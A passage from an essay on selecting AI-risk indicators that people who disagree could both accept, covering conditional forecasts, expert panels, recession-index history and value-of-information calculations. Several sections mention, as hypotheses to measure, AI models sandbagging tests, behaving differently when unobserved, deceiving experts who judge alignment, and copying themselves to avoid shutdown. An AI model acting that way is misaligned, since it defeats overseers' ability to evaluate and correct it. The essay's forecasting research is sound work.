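The dashboard's conditional forecasts may be more useful in an argument than its totals. The institute has the models forecast how the risks would change if AI capabilities advanced faster or slower than expected. Suppose the forecast risk is 3% with fast progress and 1% with slow progress, and the probability of fast progress is 40%. The total is 0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 1% = 1.8%. If the probability of fast progress rises to 60%, the total rises to 2.2%. A sceptic who rejects the 3% could still accept that fast progress has become more likely.

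Some people on both sides will distrust the source. A sceptic may think that AI models mostly repeat worries from the internet, and a pessimist may not want to rely on AI models for warnings about AI models.

### Someone has to decide

Expert opinion sometimes decides an indicator's outcome as well as its interpretation. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed experts to find informative forecasting questions. One question in their paper, *Conditional Trees*, is whether an aligned artificial general intelligence, roughly one that does what people want, will exist by 2070. To qualify, a system must pass demanding tests of ability and do well on the best available alignment tests, and surveys must show that experts believe it is aligned.

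The survey result depends on whom the organisers count as an expert. Employees of the company that built the system may be more confident in it than researchers who joined the field because they were worried. A worse problem is that a system that deceived the experts would help satisfy the survey requirement, although such deception is one of the failures the question is supposed to detect.

Using one person's stated confidence to settle a question would avoid having to choose a panel, and everyone could record the same answer. But that person might become stricter over the years, lose interest or take a job at an AI company, and the series would then change for reasons other than changes in AI.

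### Harms outside the theory

A theory-led set can miss any harm that its designers didn't think of or chose to leave out. The attackers, targets and methods that Murray and colleagues consider can be combined in 560 ways, far too many to model, so they keep a few that are plausible and mostly have precedents. They acknowledge that this favours familiar attacks over new ones, such as an AI agent using an AI-driven computer worm against self-driving cars. They think this may be justified for a twelve-month forecast, because new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the total.

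They don't claim that the method works for bias or labour market disruption, where harm spreads gradually and there may be no attacker. That limit is reasonable for one method, but it becomes a problem if a government adopts the resulting figure as "the risk from AI", because a million lost jobs would leave the figure unchanged.

The method may also understate rare disasters. The experts' ranges describe their uncertainty about the average outcome, not how widely outcomes vary. If most attacks cost $1 million but one in ten thousand costs $50 billion, the rare attacks add $5 million to the average, five times as much as the common ones. An expert who has seen only common attacks could easily leave the rare ones out of an estimate. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extremes separately.

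### Indicators that fail together

Several indicators can fail at once if they rely on the same assumption. In *A Procedure for Predicting Recessions with Leading Indicators*, Stock and Watson (1992) studied why their experimental index had failed to predict the sharp fall in the American economy in late 1990. An important reason was that the index relied on financial variables, and this recession did not follow particularly tight monetary policy. Almost all of the 45 indicators they examined had missed the downturn. The few that predicted it had given unclear signals before the recessions of the 1970s and 1980s.

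AI risk models have a similar weakness, because most of their inputs are test scores. A score may be too low because the testers didn't know how to get the best out of an AI model, or because the model was sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than it could). Murray and colleagues warn that either problem would lower the estimates in all of their scenarios at once. Low estimates in ten scenarios would then be little more reassuring than a low estimate in one.

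Treating connected quantities as independent can also bias the total. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In one, 100 attackers each make one attempt and 5% succeed. In the other, the attacks are easier, so 300 attackers try and 15% succeed. The average number of successful attacks is (5 + 45) ÷ 2 = 25. Multiplying the average number of attackers by the average success rate gives 200 × 10% = 20, which is a fifth too low. Murray and colleagues expect more people to attack when success is more likely, but their calculations don't yet include this connection.

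### When the theory changes

People should revise a theory when they learn something, but the revision can cause a break in series. In March 1979, the US government changed its index of leading indicators, a descendant of the lists that Burns and Mitchell began in the 1930s. It replaced a narrow measure of the money supply with a broader one, mainly because the narrow one had been erratic for several years. It also adjusted the weights of all twelve series in the index.

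Auerbach (1981), in *The Index of Leading Indicators*, tested the version of the index from before the change because the revised series were hard to compare with earlier periods and too little time had passed to test the new version fairly. An index whose publishers replace each failing part can look very good on past data without ever having predicted anything.

Theories of AI risk change much faster than theories of recession. If an analyst thinks the main danger is chatbots helping criminals, and two years later decides it is agents acting on their own, hardly any of the old indicators will fit the new theory. Murray and colleagues try to avoid a smaller version of this problem by excluding benchmarks scored by another AI model, since a new scorer would invalidate the old results. But they also use AI models in place of human experts, which brings back some of the difficulty.

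### Signs that both sides expect

An indicator can be accurate, neutral and relevant to a theory and still provide almost no evidence for it. Suppose a pessimist's theory gives an 80% chance that AI companies will double their spending next year, and a sceptic's theory gives a 70% chance. An observer who considers the theories equally likely then sees spending double. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the pessimist's theory becomes

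0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 53%.

The pessimist's prediction came true, but this raised the observer's probability by only three percentage points. If spending had not doubled, the probability would have fallen to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 40%. That change would have been larger because a sign that both sides expect is more informative when it fails to appear.

Collecting more signs of this kind usually helps only a little. If the pessimist is right, a typical result for ten independent signs is that eight appear and two don't. The odds are then (0.8 / 0.7)^8 × (0.2 / 0.3)^2, or about 1.3 to 1, which gives a probability of 56%. If all ten appeared, the odds would be (0.8 / 0.7)^10, or about 3.8 to 1, and the probability would be 79%, but even if the pessimist is right, this will happen only about 11% of the time.

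Real signs are rarely independent. Spending, data-centre construction, chip sales and electricity use all rise when investors are enthusiastic about AI. If ten signs always appear or fail to appear together, they count as only one sign, and the probability stays at 53%. A long list of fulfilled predictions can therefore look impressive but provide hardly any evidence.

A sign that one side considers unlikely is much more informative. If the pessimist gives it a 30% chance and the sceptic gives it 3%, observing it raises the probability that the pessimist is right from 50% to 91%.

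### Koopmans's case for theory

Theory seems like a source of trouble so far, so an analyst might collect good series first and explain them later. Burns and Mitchell did roughly this for recessions. Koopmans (1947) raised three objections to their book *Measuring Business Cycles* in his review, *Measurement Without Theory*.

Koopmans first argued that nobody can choose data series without a theory, so leaving the theory out only hides the reasons for the choice. To study how business cycles had changed over time, Burns and Mitchell used seven series, including pig-iron production, orders for railway freight cars and the short-term money-market interest rate. They justified the selection in a few lines, saying that theoretical studies stressed these activities and that the records were long. Koopmans answered that a series is relevant only given some idea of what causes fluctuations and how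 they affect society. For example, large swings in that interest rate may be unimportant if employment stays stable.

When Burns and Mitchell looked for cycles, they assumed that many series moved around one common cycle. Koopmans compared this with the psychologist Charles Spearman's idea that one mental factor underlies all abilities. The Epoch Capabilities Index rests on a similar assumption, because it gives each AI model a single number for capability. That assumption may be a good first approximation, but it is a theory of what capability is like.

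Koopmans's second objection was that patterns without an explanation can't guide policy. He called such a pattern "an instrument of unknown reliability", because nobody knows whether it will hold after a change in people's behaviour or in the law. Suppose AI incidents always rose a year after data-centre power did. A government might consider limiting data centres. If more power leads to more capable and more dangerous models, the limit could help. If both figures rise because more people are using AI, companies could serve those people with more efficient chips, and incidents would keep rising. The pattern is the same in both cases, so the government would need to know what causes it to judge whether the limit would work.

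The third objection was statistical. Burns and Mitchell reduced decades of monthly data to a few measures of each cycle, such as its length and the size of its swings. Koopmans thought this wasted information that a researcher could use by making explicit assumptions about how people respond to events and how random shocks build up. He admitted that the conclusions would then depend on assumptions that the same data often can't test.

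### Vining's defence of exploration

Rutledge Vining, an economist at the National Bureau of Economic Research, replied to Koopmans in 1949. Fucidji and Neris describe the exchange in *Another look at Wesley C. Mitchell’s Economic Methodology*, which is sympathetic to Mitchell. Vining assumed that a good observer has some theory in mind. He objected that Koopmans wanted everyone to use one particular kind, built from the decisions of individual people and firms, before anyone had shown that it worked. Burns and Mitchell were still looking for hypotheses, and Vining thought it was too early to use advanced methods for testing them.

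He also doubted that the behaviour of individuals explains everything about an economy. The whole may behave in ways that nobody could work out from its parts. Similarly, a study of one AI agent might not predict what a thousand agents do when they can exchange messages.

Koopmans answered that economists have good access to individual behaviour, because they can interview people and reflect on their own decisions. Vining asked again for evidence that equations built from such knowledge stay stable over time. Fucidji and Neris add that Burns and Mitchell chose their series after studying nine theories of the business cycle. I think this partly supports Koopmans, because readers of their book can't easily see how those theories affected the choice.

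In remarks at a 1948 meeting, reprinted in *Current Research in Business Cycles*, Burns (1954) said he thought nobody could settle the dispute in the abstract, and he wanted to judge methods by their results. As far as he could find out, nobody was keeping a reasonably full record of how well economists' models had predicted events. He proposed a file for each model, which an analyst would check every year against what had happened. The analyst would publish the errors, sorted by type of model, so that others could learn which features led to success.

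### Auerbach's test

Auerbach later ran the kind of test Burns had in mind on the government's index of leading indicators. Its compilers had scored many series on the six criteria that Moore and Shiskin used, then weighted the chosen twelve by their scores. The weights ranged only from 0.930 to 1.079, and Auerbach found that an index with equal weights was indistinguishable from the official one.

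The index helped to predict unemployment and industrial production between 1949 and 1977. Auerbach then estimated the weights that best fitted the same data. These weights improved the fit significantly for unemployment but not for industrial production. Some of them were negative, and they changed considerably between the first and second halves of the period.

In a harder test, he estimated the equations on data up to October 1973 and used them to predict the next four years, which included the worst recession since the war. The table shows how much each index reduced the typical error compared with a forecast that used no index.

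| Index | Unemployment | Industrial production |
|---|---:|---:|
| Official weights | 13% | 26% |
| Best-fitting weights | 6% | 20% |

The simple index did better than the one that had fitted the past more closely. For unemployment, though, the official index improved the forecast only in the first two years. In the last two, the forecast without any index was more accurate.

Auerbach's results are good evidence that people can choose useful series without agreeing on a full theory. They don't resolve Koopmans's objection about policy, because being able to predict unemployment doesn't mean knowing how to reduce it. Auerbach also fitted his alternative weights to past data rather than deriving them from an economic theory, so the test doesn't show that theory makes forecasts worse.

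Nobody could repeat his test for AI risk, because there are no past catastrophes to check an index against.

### Dangers without a precedent

When a danger is unprecedented, only a theory can guide the search for it. For example, the idea of testing whether a model behaves differently when it thinks nobody is watching comes from the theory that a model with a hidden goal would have a reason to behave well during testing. Data on past harms would not suggest this test, because the harm has not happened.

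Public health officials face a similar situation when they monitor animal viruses that have never caused a human epidemic. They choose which viruses to monitor based on what they know about how viruses infect cells and spread. They may choose badly, but if they counted human deaths from those viruses instead, the count would stay at zero until it was too late to prevent an epidemic.

This argument justifies having a theory-led set, but not confidence in any particular theory. Two people can agree that they need a theory to decide what to measure and still choose completely different things. A useful set should therefore include early signs that would count against its own theory, such as models continuing to behave the same way with and without supervision as they become more capable.

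### What it helps to state openly

Stating the theory openly largely solves the problem of hidden choices. Readers can see why each indicator is on the list and remove any whose reasons they reject. It also makes revisions much less damaging. If the maintainers date each version and keep publishing the old one beside the new one for a year or two, readers can tell whether the results changed because the world changed or because the maintainers changed their minds. Burns's files would work well here, provided that nobody quietly drops the file for a theory that is doing badly.

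An indicator set built on a theory of AI risk helps less with harms outside that theory. Its designers can list the harms they have left out, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack figure for the total risk, but the list won't include harms they haven't thought of. Broad totals, such as all money lost to fraud, may capture some of those.

When several indicators could fail together, the people who choose them can write down which single mistake would make each one wrong. If eight out of ten depend on AI models performing as well as they can in tests, readers will then know not to count them as eight separate pieces of evidence. The set will still depend on that assumption until someone adds a different kind of indicator, such as reports from victims.

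Disputes over who decides are harder to resolve. Researchers can publish their definition of deception and the full records of each test, and a second panel can then classify the same runs. This would expose careless or biased judging, but it would not settle a disagreement about what deception is. People who disagree could still each use their own definition to calculate a rate from the same records.

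If both sides write down how likely they think each sign is before anyone collects data, openness can reveal weak signs early, though it can't make them stronger. Where the answers are 80% and 70%, the result would do little to favor either side, so they can skip collecting data on that sign.

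## Finding indicators that people who disagree would both accept

Writing down probabilities in advance exposes weak indicators, but people still have to come up with better ones. McCaslin and colleagues developed a method for this called conditional trees. Experts name events that would change their minds about AI risk, a team of writers turns those events into questions with definite answers, and forecasters estimate how much each answer would change their own views.

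### From an interview to a question

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a world population below 5,000. They then brainstormed events that they considered at least 10% likely by an early date, often 2030, and that would make them much more worried. Each interviewee chose the best idea, added detail, and re-estimated the extinction risk assuming the event had happened. Most then did the same for two later dates, such as 2050 and 2070. The result is a tree in which each event is a fork and each path ends in a different probability of extinction.

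The experts' ideas were usually too vague to settle. One expert suggested an AI accident that killed more than 100 people or caused over $1 billion in damage. The final question has a deadline of 2050, requires the damage to occur within one year, and excludes accidents that later analyses blame entirely on human error or malice. Investigators may still disagree about whether the operators were entirely to blame.

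The writers drafted several versions of each question and looked for cases in which the answer would be misleading. They also moved thresholds that made one answer nearly certain, because people learn little from a question they can already answer.

This produced 75 questions, too many for careful forecasts. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. McCaslin et al. used these quick answers, and rankings by colleagues who knew the experts' views, to choose a shorter list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. Eleven experts who were worried about AI answered three or six questions each.

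### How much an answer is worth

The value of information is how much a forecaster expects to learn from an answer. McCaslin and colleagues calculate it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If a forecast of a yes-or-no event moves from p to q, the divergence in bits is

KL = q × log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p))

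The divergence is zero if the forecast does not change. The value of information is the average of the divergences after "yes" and after "no", weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each answer is.

Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10%. She gives some earlier event a 30% chance and would raise her forecast to 20% if it happened. Her forecast if it doesn't happen must be 5.7%, because the weighted average of the two forecasts has to be 10% (0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5.7% = 10%). The divergence is 0.064 bits for the move to 20% and 0.017 bits for the move to 5.7%. The value of information is 0.3 × 0.064 + 0.7 × 0.017, or about 0.031 bits.

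To judge whether 0.031 bits is a lot, we can compare it with the most she could learn. An oracle who told her whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all her uncertainty. Her expected gain would be the entropy of her forecast, which is −0.1 × log₂(0.1) − 0.9 × log₂(0.9), or 0.469 bits. The question therefore provides 6.7% of the maximum. Dividing by the maximum lets us compare people with very different forecasts, because even an excellent question would give very few bits to someone who is almost certain that no catastrophe will happen.

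The divergence and the fall in entropy are equal only on average over both answers, but McCaslin and colleagues equate them for a "yes" alone. In the example, a "yes" raises the entropy from 0.469 to 0.722 bits, because a forecast of 20% is closer to 50% than a forecast of 10% is. A "no" lowers it to 0.316 bits, and the weighted average of the two is 0.438 bits, 0.031 below the starting point. So an alarming answer can be very informative even when it leaves the forecaster less sure.

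### When an answer brings two people closer

An event can inform both sides of an argument without reducing their disagreement. McCaslin and colleagues therefore use a second measure, the value of discrimination, which is how much learning the answer to a question should reduce the disagreement between two people.

Disagreement between two people is measured by adding up how much each would gain by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. For forecasts a and b, this sum is (a − b) × log₂(odds of a ÷ odds of b), where the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p). An indicator's value of discrimination is the current disagreement minus the disagreement expected once the indicator question is answered. If the two people disagree about how likely the indicator event is, the calculation uses the geometric mean of their odds as a compromise.

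Suppose a pessimist puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 1%. Both give the same event a 30% chance, and both would double their risk estimates if it happened.

| | Pessimist | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Now | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| If the event happens | 40% | 2% | 38 points |
| If it doesn't | 11.4% | 0.6% | 10.9 points |

Learning the answer is worth 9.9% of the maximum to the pessimist and 3.5% to the sceptic. But the expected gap between them afterwards is 0.3 × 38 + 0.7 × 10.9, or 19 points, the same as it is now. Measured in bits, their expected disagreement rises slightly, from 0.88 to 0.91, so the value of discrimination is negative.

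The same thing happens whenever two people agree about how likely the event is. The forecasts each person might hold after learning the answer average out to their present forecast, so the gap between the two people averages out to the present gap. Widening the gap also raises the measure in bits more than an equal narrowing lowers it. So two people can expect an answer to bring them closer on this measure only if they disagree about how likely the event is.

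Suppose the pessimist gives the event an 80% chance and the sceptic gives it 10%. If it happens, the pessimist's forecast moves to 24% and the sceptic's to 8%. If it doesn't, their forecasts move to 4% and 0.2%. Their odds for the event are 4 and 1/9, with a geometric mean of 2/3, or a probability of 40%. If we use that probability to weight the two outcomes, the expected disagreement falls from 0.88 to 0.21 bits, or by about three-quarters. Either outcome will surprise one of them, and that person will make the larger change relative to their starting forecast.

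### What the forecasters found informative

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their interview questions with ten popular questions about AI from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. For questions with answers due by 2030, the superforecasters found the interview questions nine times as informative as the popular ones on average (p = 0.025). For later dates the ratio was eleven, but that difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). Questions about AI-made films and about language models playing chess were among the least informative popular ones.

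This comparison somewhat favours the interview questions. Superforecasters had helped select most of them as informative, whereas the platform questions were chosen for their popularity. Two interview questions that the researchers drew at random from the bottom half of the first round scored 0.02% and 0.26% of the maximum, no better than many of the platform questions. Part of the advantage therefore probably comes from the filtering. The filter was also unreliable, since the highest-scoring question initially failed it.

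The table shows the average percentage of the maximum for eight of the interview questions.

| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI kills over a million people, and the world's response doesn't reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI systems keep many people from voting, travelling, or using their money or the internet | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
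| Developers shut down a costly AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| A panel judges that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI spending is high, alignment looks very hard, and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned artificial general intelligence exists | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI systems make large purchases autonomously | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.98% |

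Superforecasters tended to prefer questions about concrete harm, while the experts also valued questions about alignment. If there were no aligned system in 2070, experts would raise their estimate of the risk, multiplying it by 1.5 on average, while superforecasters would lower theirs, multiplying it by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters may have taken this as a sign that nobody had built general AI at all.

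These averages come from very few people, so one unusual answer can dominate them. One superforecaster gave the second event in the table a 0.5% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. This made the question worth 25% of the maximum for that person, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. Replacing the published average of 3.55% with the average of those seven would reduce the interview questions' advantage for 2030 from ninefold to about sixfold. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant.

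The forecasts also changed for reasons that had little to do with the questions. Several months after the main survey, seven superforecasters estimated the risk under all sixteen combinations of answers to four questions. Their average estimate of extinction risk before learning any answer had risen from 0.25% to 0.94%, mostly because one person had moved from 1% to 4.2%. They would multiply their estimate by 10.7 if all four alarming events happened, and by 0.3 if none did.

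People find conditional forecasts difficult. Someone who puts extinction at 1% and an event at 50% can't consistently put extinction above 2% if the event happens, because the two together would then be more likely than extinction itself. Forecasters often broke this rule at first, and the survey software prompted them to revise their answers. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI models also did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a test about a year earlier. It also warns that a conditional forecast doesn't show what causes what, which matters less for an indicator than for a policy.

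### Eight weeks of argument

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute also ran an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents carry out jointly. It recruited eleven AI experts who were worried about the technology and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read, argued and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their forecasts of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median worried participant.

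The two groups barely converged. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants didn't attribute their changes to the arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so lack of understanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement.

One of the best cruxes for 2030 was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics who distrusted long theoretical arguments said a demonstration would shift their views. The worried group would become somewhat less worried if several more years of progress produced no such finding. But resolving one of the top cruxes would be expected to close only about 1.2 points (5%) of the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of opponents.

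The wording of such a question can itself be a problem. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement objected that one criterion on its list was much harder to meet than the others and would take a team of human engineers.

Economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which people often cite in arguments about risk, were weak cruxes. One likely reason is that the groups expect much of the same progress. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%, so neither group could expect the arrival of such a system to bring their views on risk much closer. They disagreed far more about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI displacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

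Both groups also found it highly informative to know whether their own peers would change their minds. This is reasonable for individuals, because their peers may have noticed something they missed, but it would work badly as a public indicator, because everyone could end up waiting for everyone else to do so first.

### Rivals who expect the same next few years

*AI 2027* has looked for cruxes with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* and expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. At a workshop in July 2025, members of both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

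Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists what the two camps agree on. Neither would be very surprised if AI systems still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. Both expect AI systems to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, possibly including ARC-AGI-3, so GPT-6 Astra's high scores on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 give little reason to prefer one camp's view to the other's.

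The two sides disagree about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* states the *AI 2027* team's view that such a loop will begin within two to ten years and make AI far more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect outside bottlenecks, such as the need for real-world data, to limit what it can achieve, but they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement. Such an event could bring the two sides closer, because they disagree about how likely it is but agree that it matters. It still needs an operational definition. The nearest existing data series is AI companies' figures on research automation, but access to these is limited and they depend on judgement.

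Flight booking errors could provide a simpler indicator. Researchers could give AI systems 1,000 ordinary bookings every few months and count how many ended with the wrong ticket. Both camps would record the same number. The *AI 2027* team thinks AI companies will plausibly fix such failures within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take much longer. The counts would therefore become more informative in the 2030s, when the two predictions diverge.

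The rivals wrote in that article that they were working together on indicators that would distinguish the two futures, but they had not yet agreed on a set. They also agree that companies should promptly publish capability trends and safety incidents, because rapid progress in secret would be dangerous whichever camp is right.

### The expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) tests rival expectations by asking many people for forecasts and checking them later. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and people with strong forecasting records, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In Mogensen and Stockton's article, Ajeya Cotra calls LEAP perhaps the most flexible forecasting tool available, because panellists also explain the worldviews behind their predictions.

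*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even if the experts all agreed, much of the uncertainty would remain.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's forecasts from May and June 2026 of whether an event driven by AI will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median forecast was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters, while the public's figure was 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives a rough probability of 16% to 18% by that date. Such an event could change many people's views of the danger, but it probably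 wouldn't do much to settle differences between experts and superforecasters, because they give it such similar odds.

The panel also estimated the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. If AI progress is slow up to 2030, the median expert puts the probability at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 5% and 10%. Someone who considered the two scenarios equally likely would forecast 6% for 2100, and learning which one was true would score 6.8% of the maximum, which is high by the standards of the conditional trees. But "rapid" here means AI that matches or surpasses the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks, which would be a drastic change in itself.

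### Drastic events and ordinary series

People would learn the most about catastrophic risk from events that mostly nobody wants to wait for. The superforecasters' top question involves a million deaths, and on average they gave "yes" only a 6% chance.

The value of information is an average over possible answers, so a question can rank first even if its most likely answer would barely change anyone's estimate. For the superforecaster who would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 10% if the event happened, about 92% of the value came from the 0.5% chance that it would. In the other 99.5% of cases, the estimate would fall only from 0.1% to 0.05%, and a reader who checked every year would see "no" each time.

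Ordinary series provide new figures regularly, but people already expect most of what those figures show. An event with a 50% chance can at most double a forecast, and few come close. Revenue from deep learning did best among the interview questions that a reader could follow as a series, averaging 1.68% of the maximum for superforecasters. That average probably depends on one or two people, because the question fell to the middle of the ranking after an adjustment for how each person scored questions in general. Among the experts, questions due by 2030 averaged 0.63% of the maximum, compared with 5.9% for later ones, one of the study's few statistically significant differences (p = 0.043).

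Lowering the threshold for a drastic event can produce an indicator that gives results sooner. The question about shutting down a power-seeking AI system scored in the top half for both groups, but it covers only systems that cost more than $5 million. A yearly count of all such shutdowns, listing what each system cost, would provide figures long before 2050. Each shutdown would be weaker evidence, and the count would depend on how openly companies reported them.

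Researchers could also replace the question of extinction with a narrower one, such as how fast AI is changing crime. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expects $35 billion in 2028 if AI progress is slow and $50 billion if it is rapid. The FBI publishes this figure regularly, and it can distinguish the two scenarios, though a rise could also mean that more victims had reported their losses. It provides much less evidence about whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity.

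### A procedure for choosing

A group of sceptics and pessimists could choose indicators in four steps.

1. Screen the candidates. Drop any series that falls below the group's minimum for neutrality or for relevance to the question at hand, and turn each survivor into a question with a date and a threshold. For cybercrime in 2028, a threshold of $20 billion would be useless because losses have already passed it. A threshold of about $42 billion lies between the panel's two forecasts.
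2. Rank the questions by both values. Each person writes down the probability of the main outcome, the probability of a "yes", and what they would think after a "yes". A spreadsheet can calculate the forecast after a "no", flag impossible combinations, and work out both values. The group should recalculate the ranking without each person in turn, to see whether it depends on one unusual answer.
3. Drop duplicates. If two questions will almost certainly have the same answer, keep only one.
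4. Fix the readings in advance. The group records which source and edition will settle each question, who will decide unclear cases, and what each person has said they will believe after either answer.

The two rankings will often differ, and averaging them would hide why. A question with a high value of information for both sides but a negative value of discrimination is still worth tracking, because it helps each side form its own view. The group just shouldn't spend time on it as a way to settle the argument. A question that changes only the sceptics' views can also be useful, if the list includes others that could change the pessimists' views.

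Checking for duplicates takes the most work. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, too many to forecast, but they form only 45 pairs, each with four combinations. The group could start with the pairs of questions that look most alike, such as those on chip sales and data-centre construction. The adversarial collaboration didn't collect forecasts for combinations of answers, so nobody knows how much of the gap its cruxes would jointly close.

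An indicator's exact wording affects its reading, as one of the panel's questions showed. The question was whether the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and the median expert gave this a 50% chance. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute didn't count this as a "yes", because Anthropic had already released the models. A sceptic and a pessimist who had agreed only on the general idea of "a government restriction" would probably disagree about whether the suspension counted.

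Recording what each person expects to believe after a question is answered is just as important, because people are often vague about whether they have changed their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as complicated. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying their forecasters again from 2030, once the first questions have answers, to compare their new forecasts with the ones they predicted. Someone who said that a "yes" would take them from 10% to 20%, but is still at 10% afterwards, may have a good reason, such as other evidence that has since appeared. Because the prediction is on record, the other side can ask what that evidence was.
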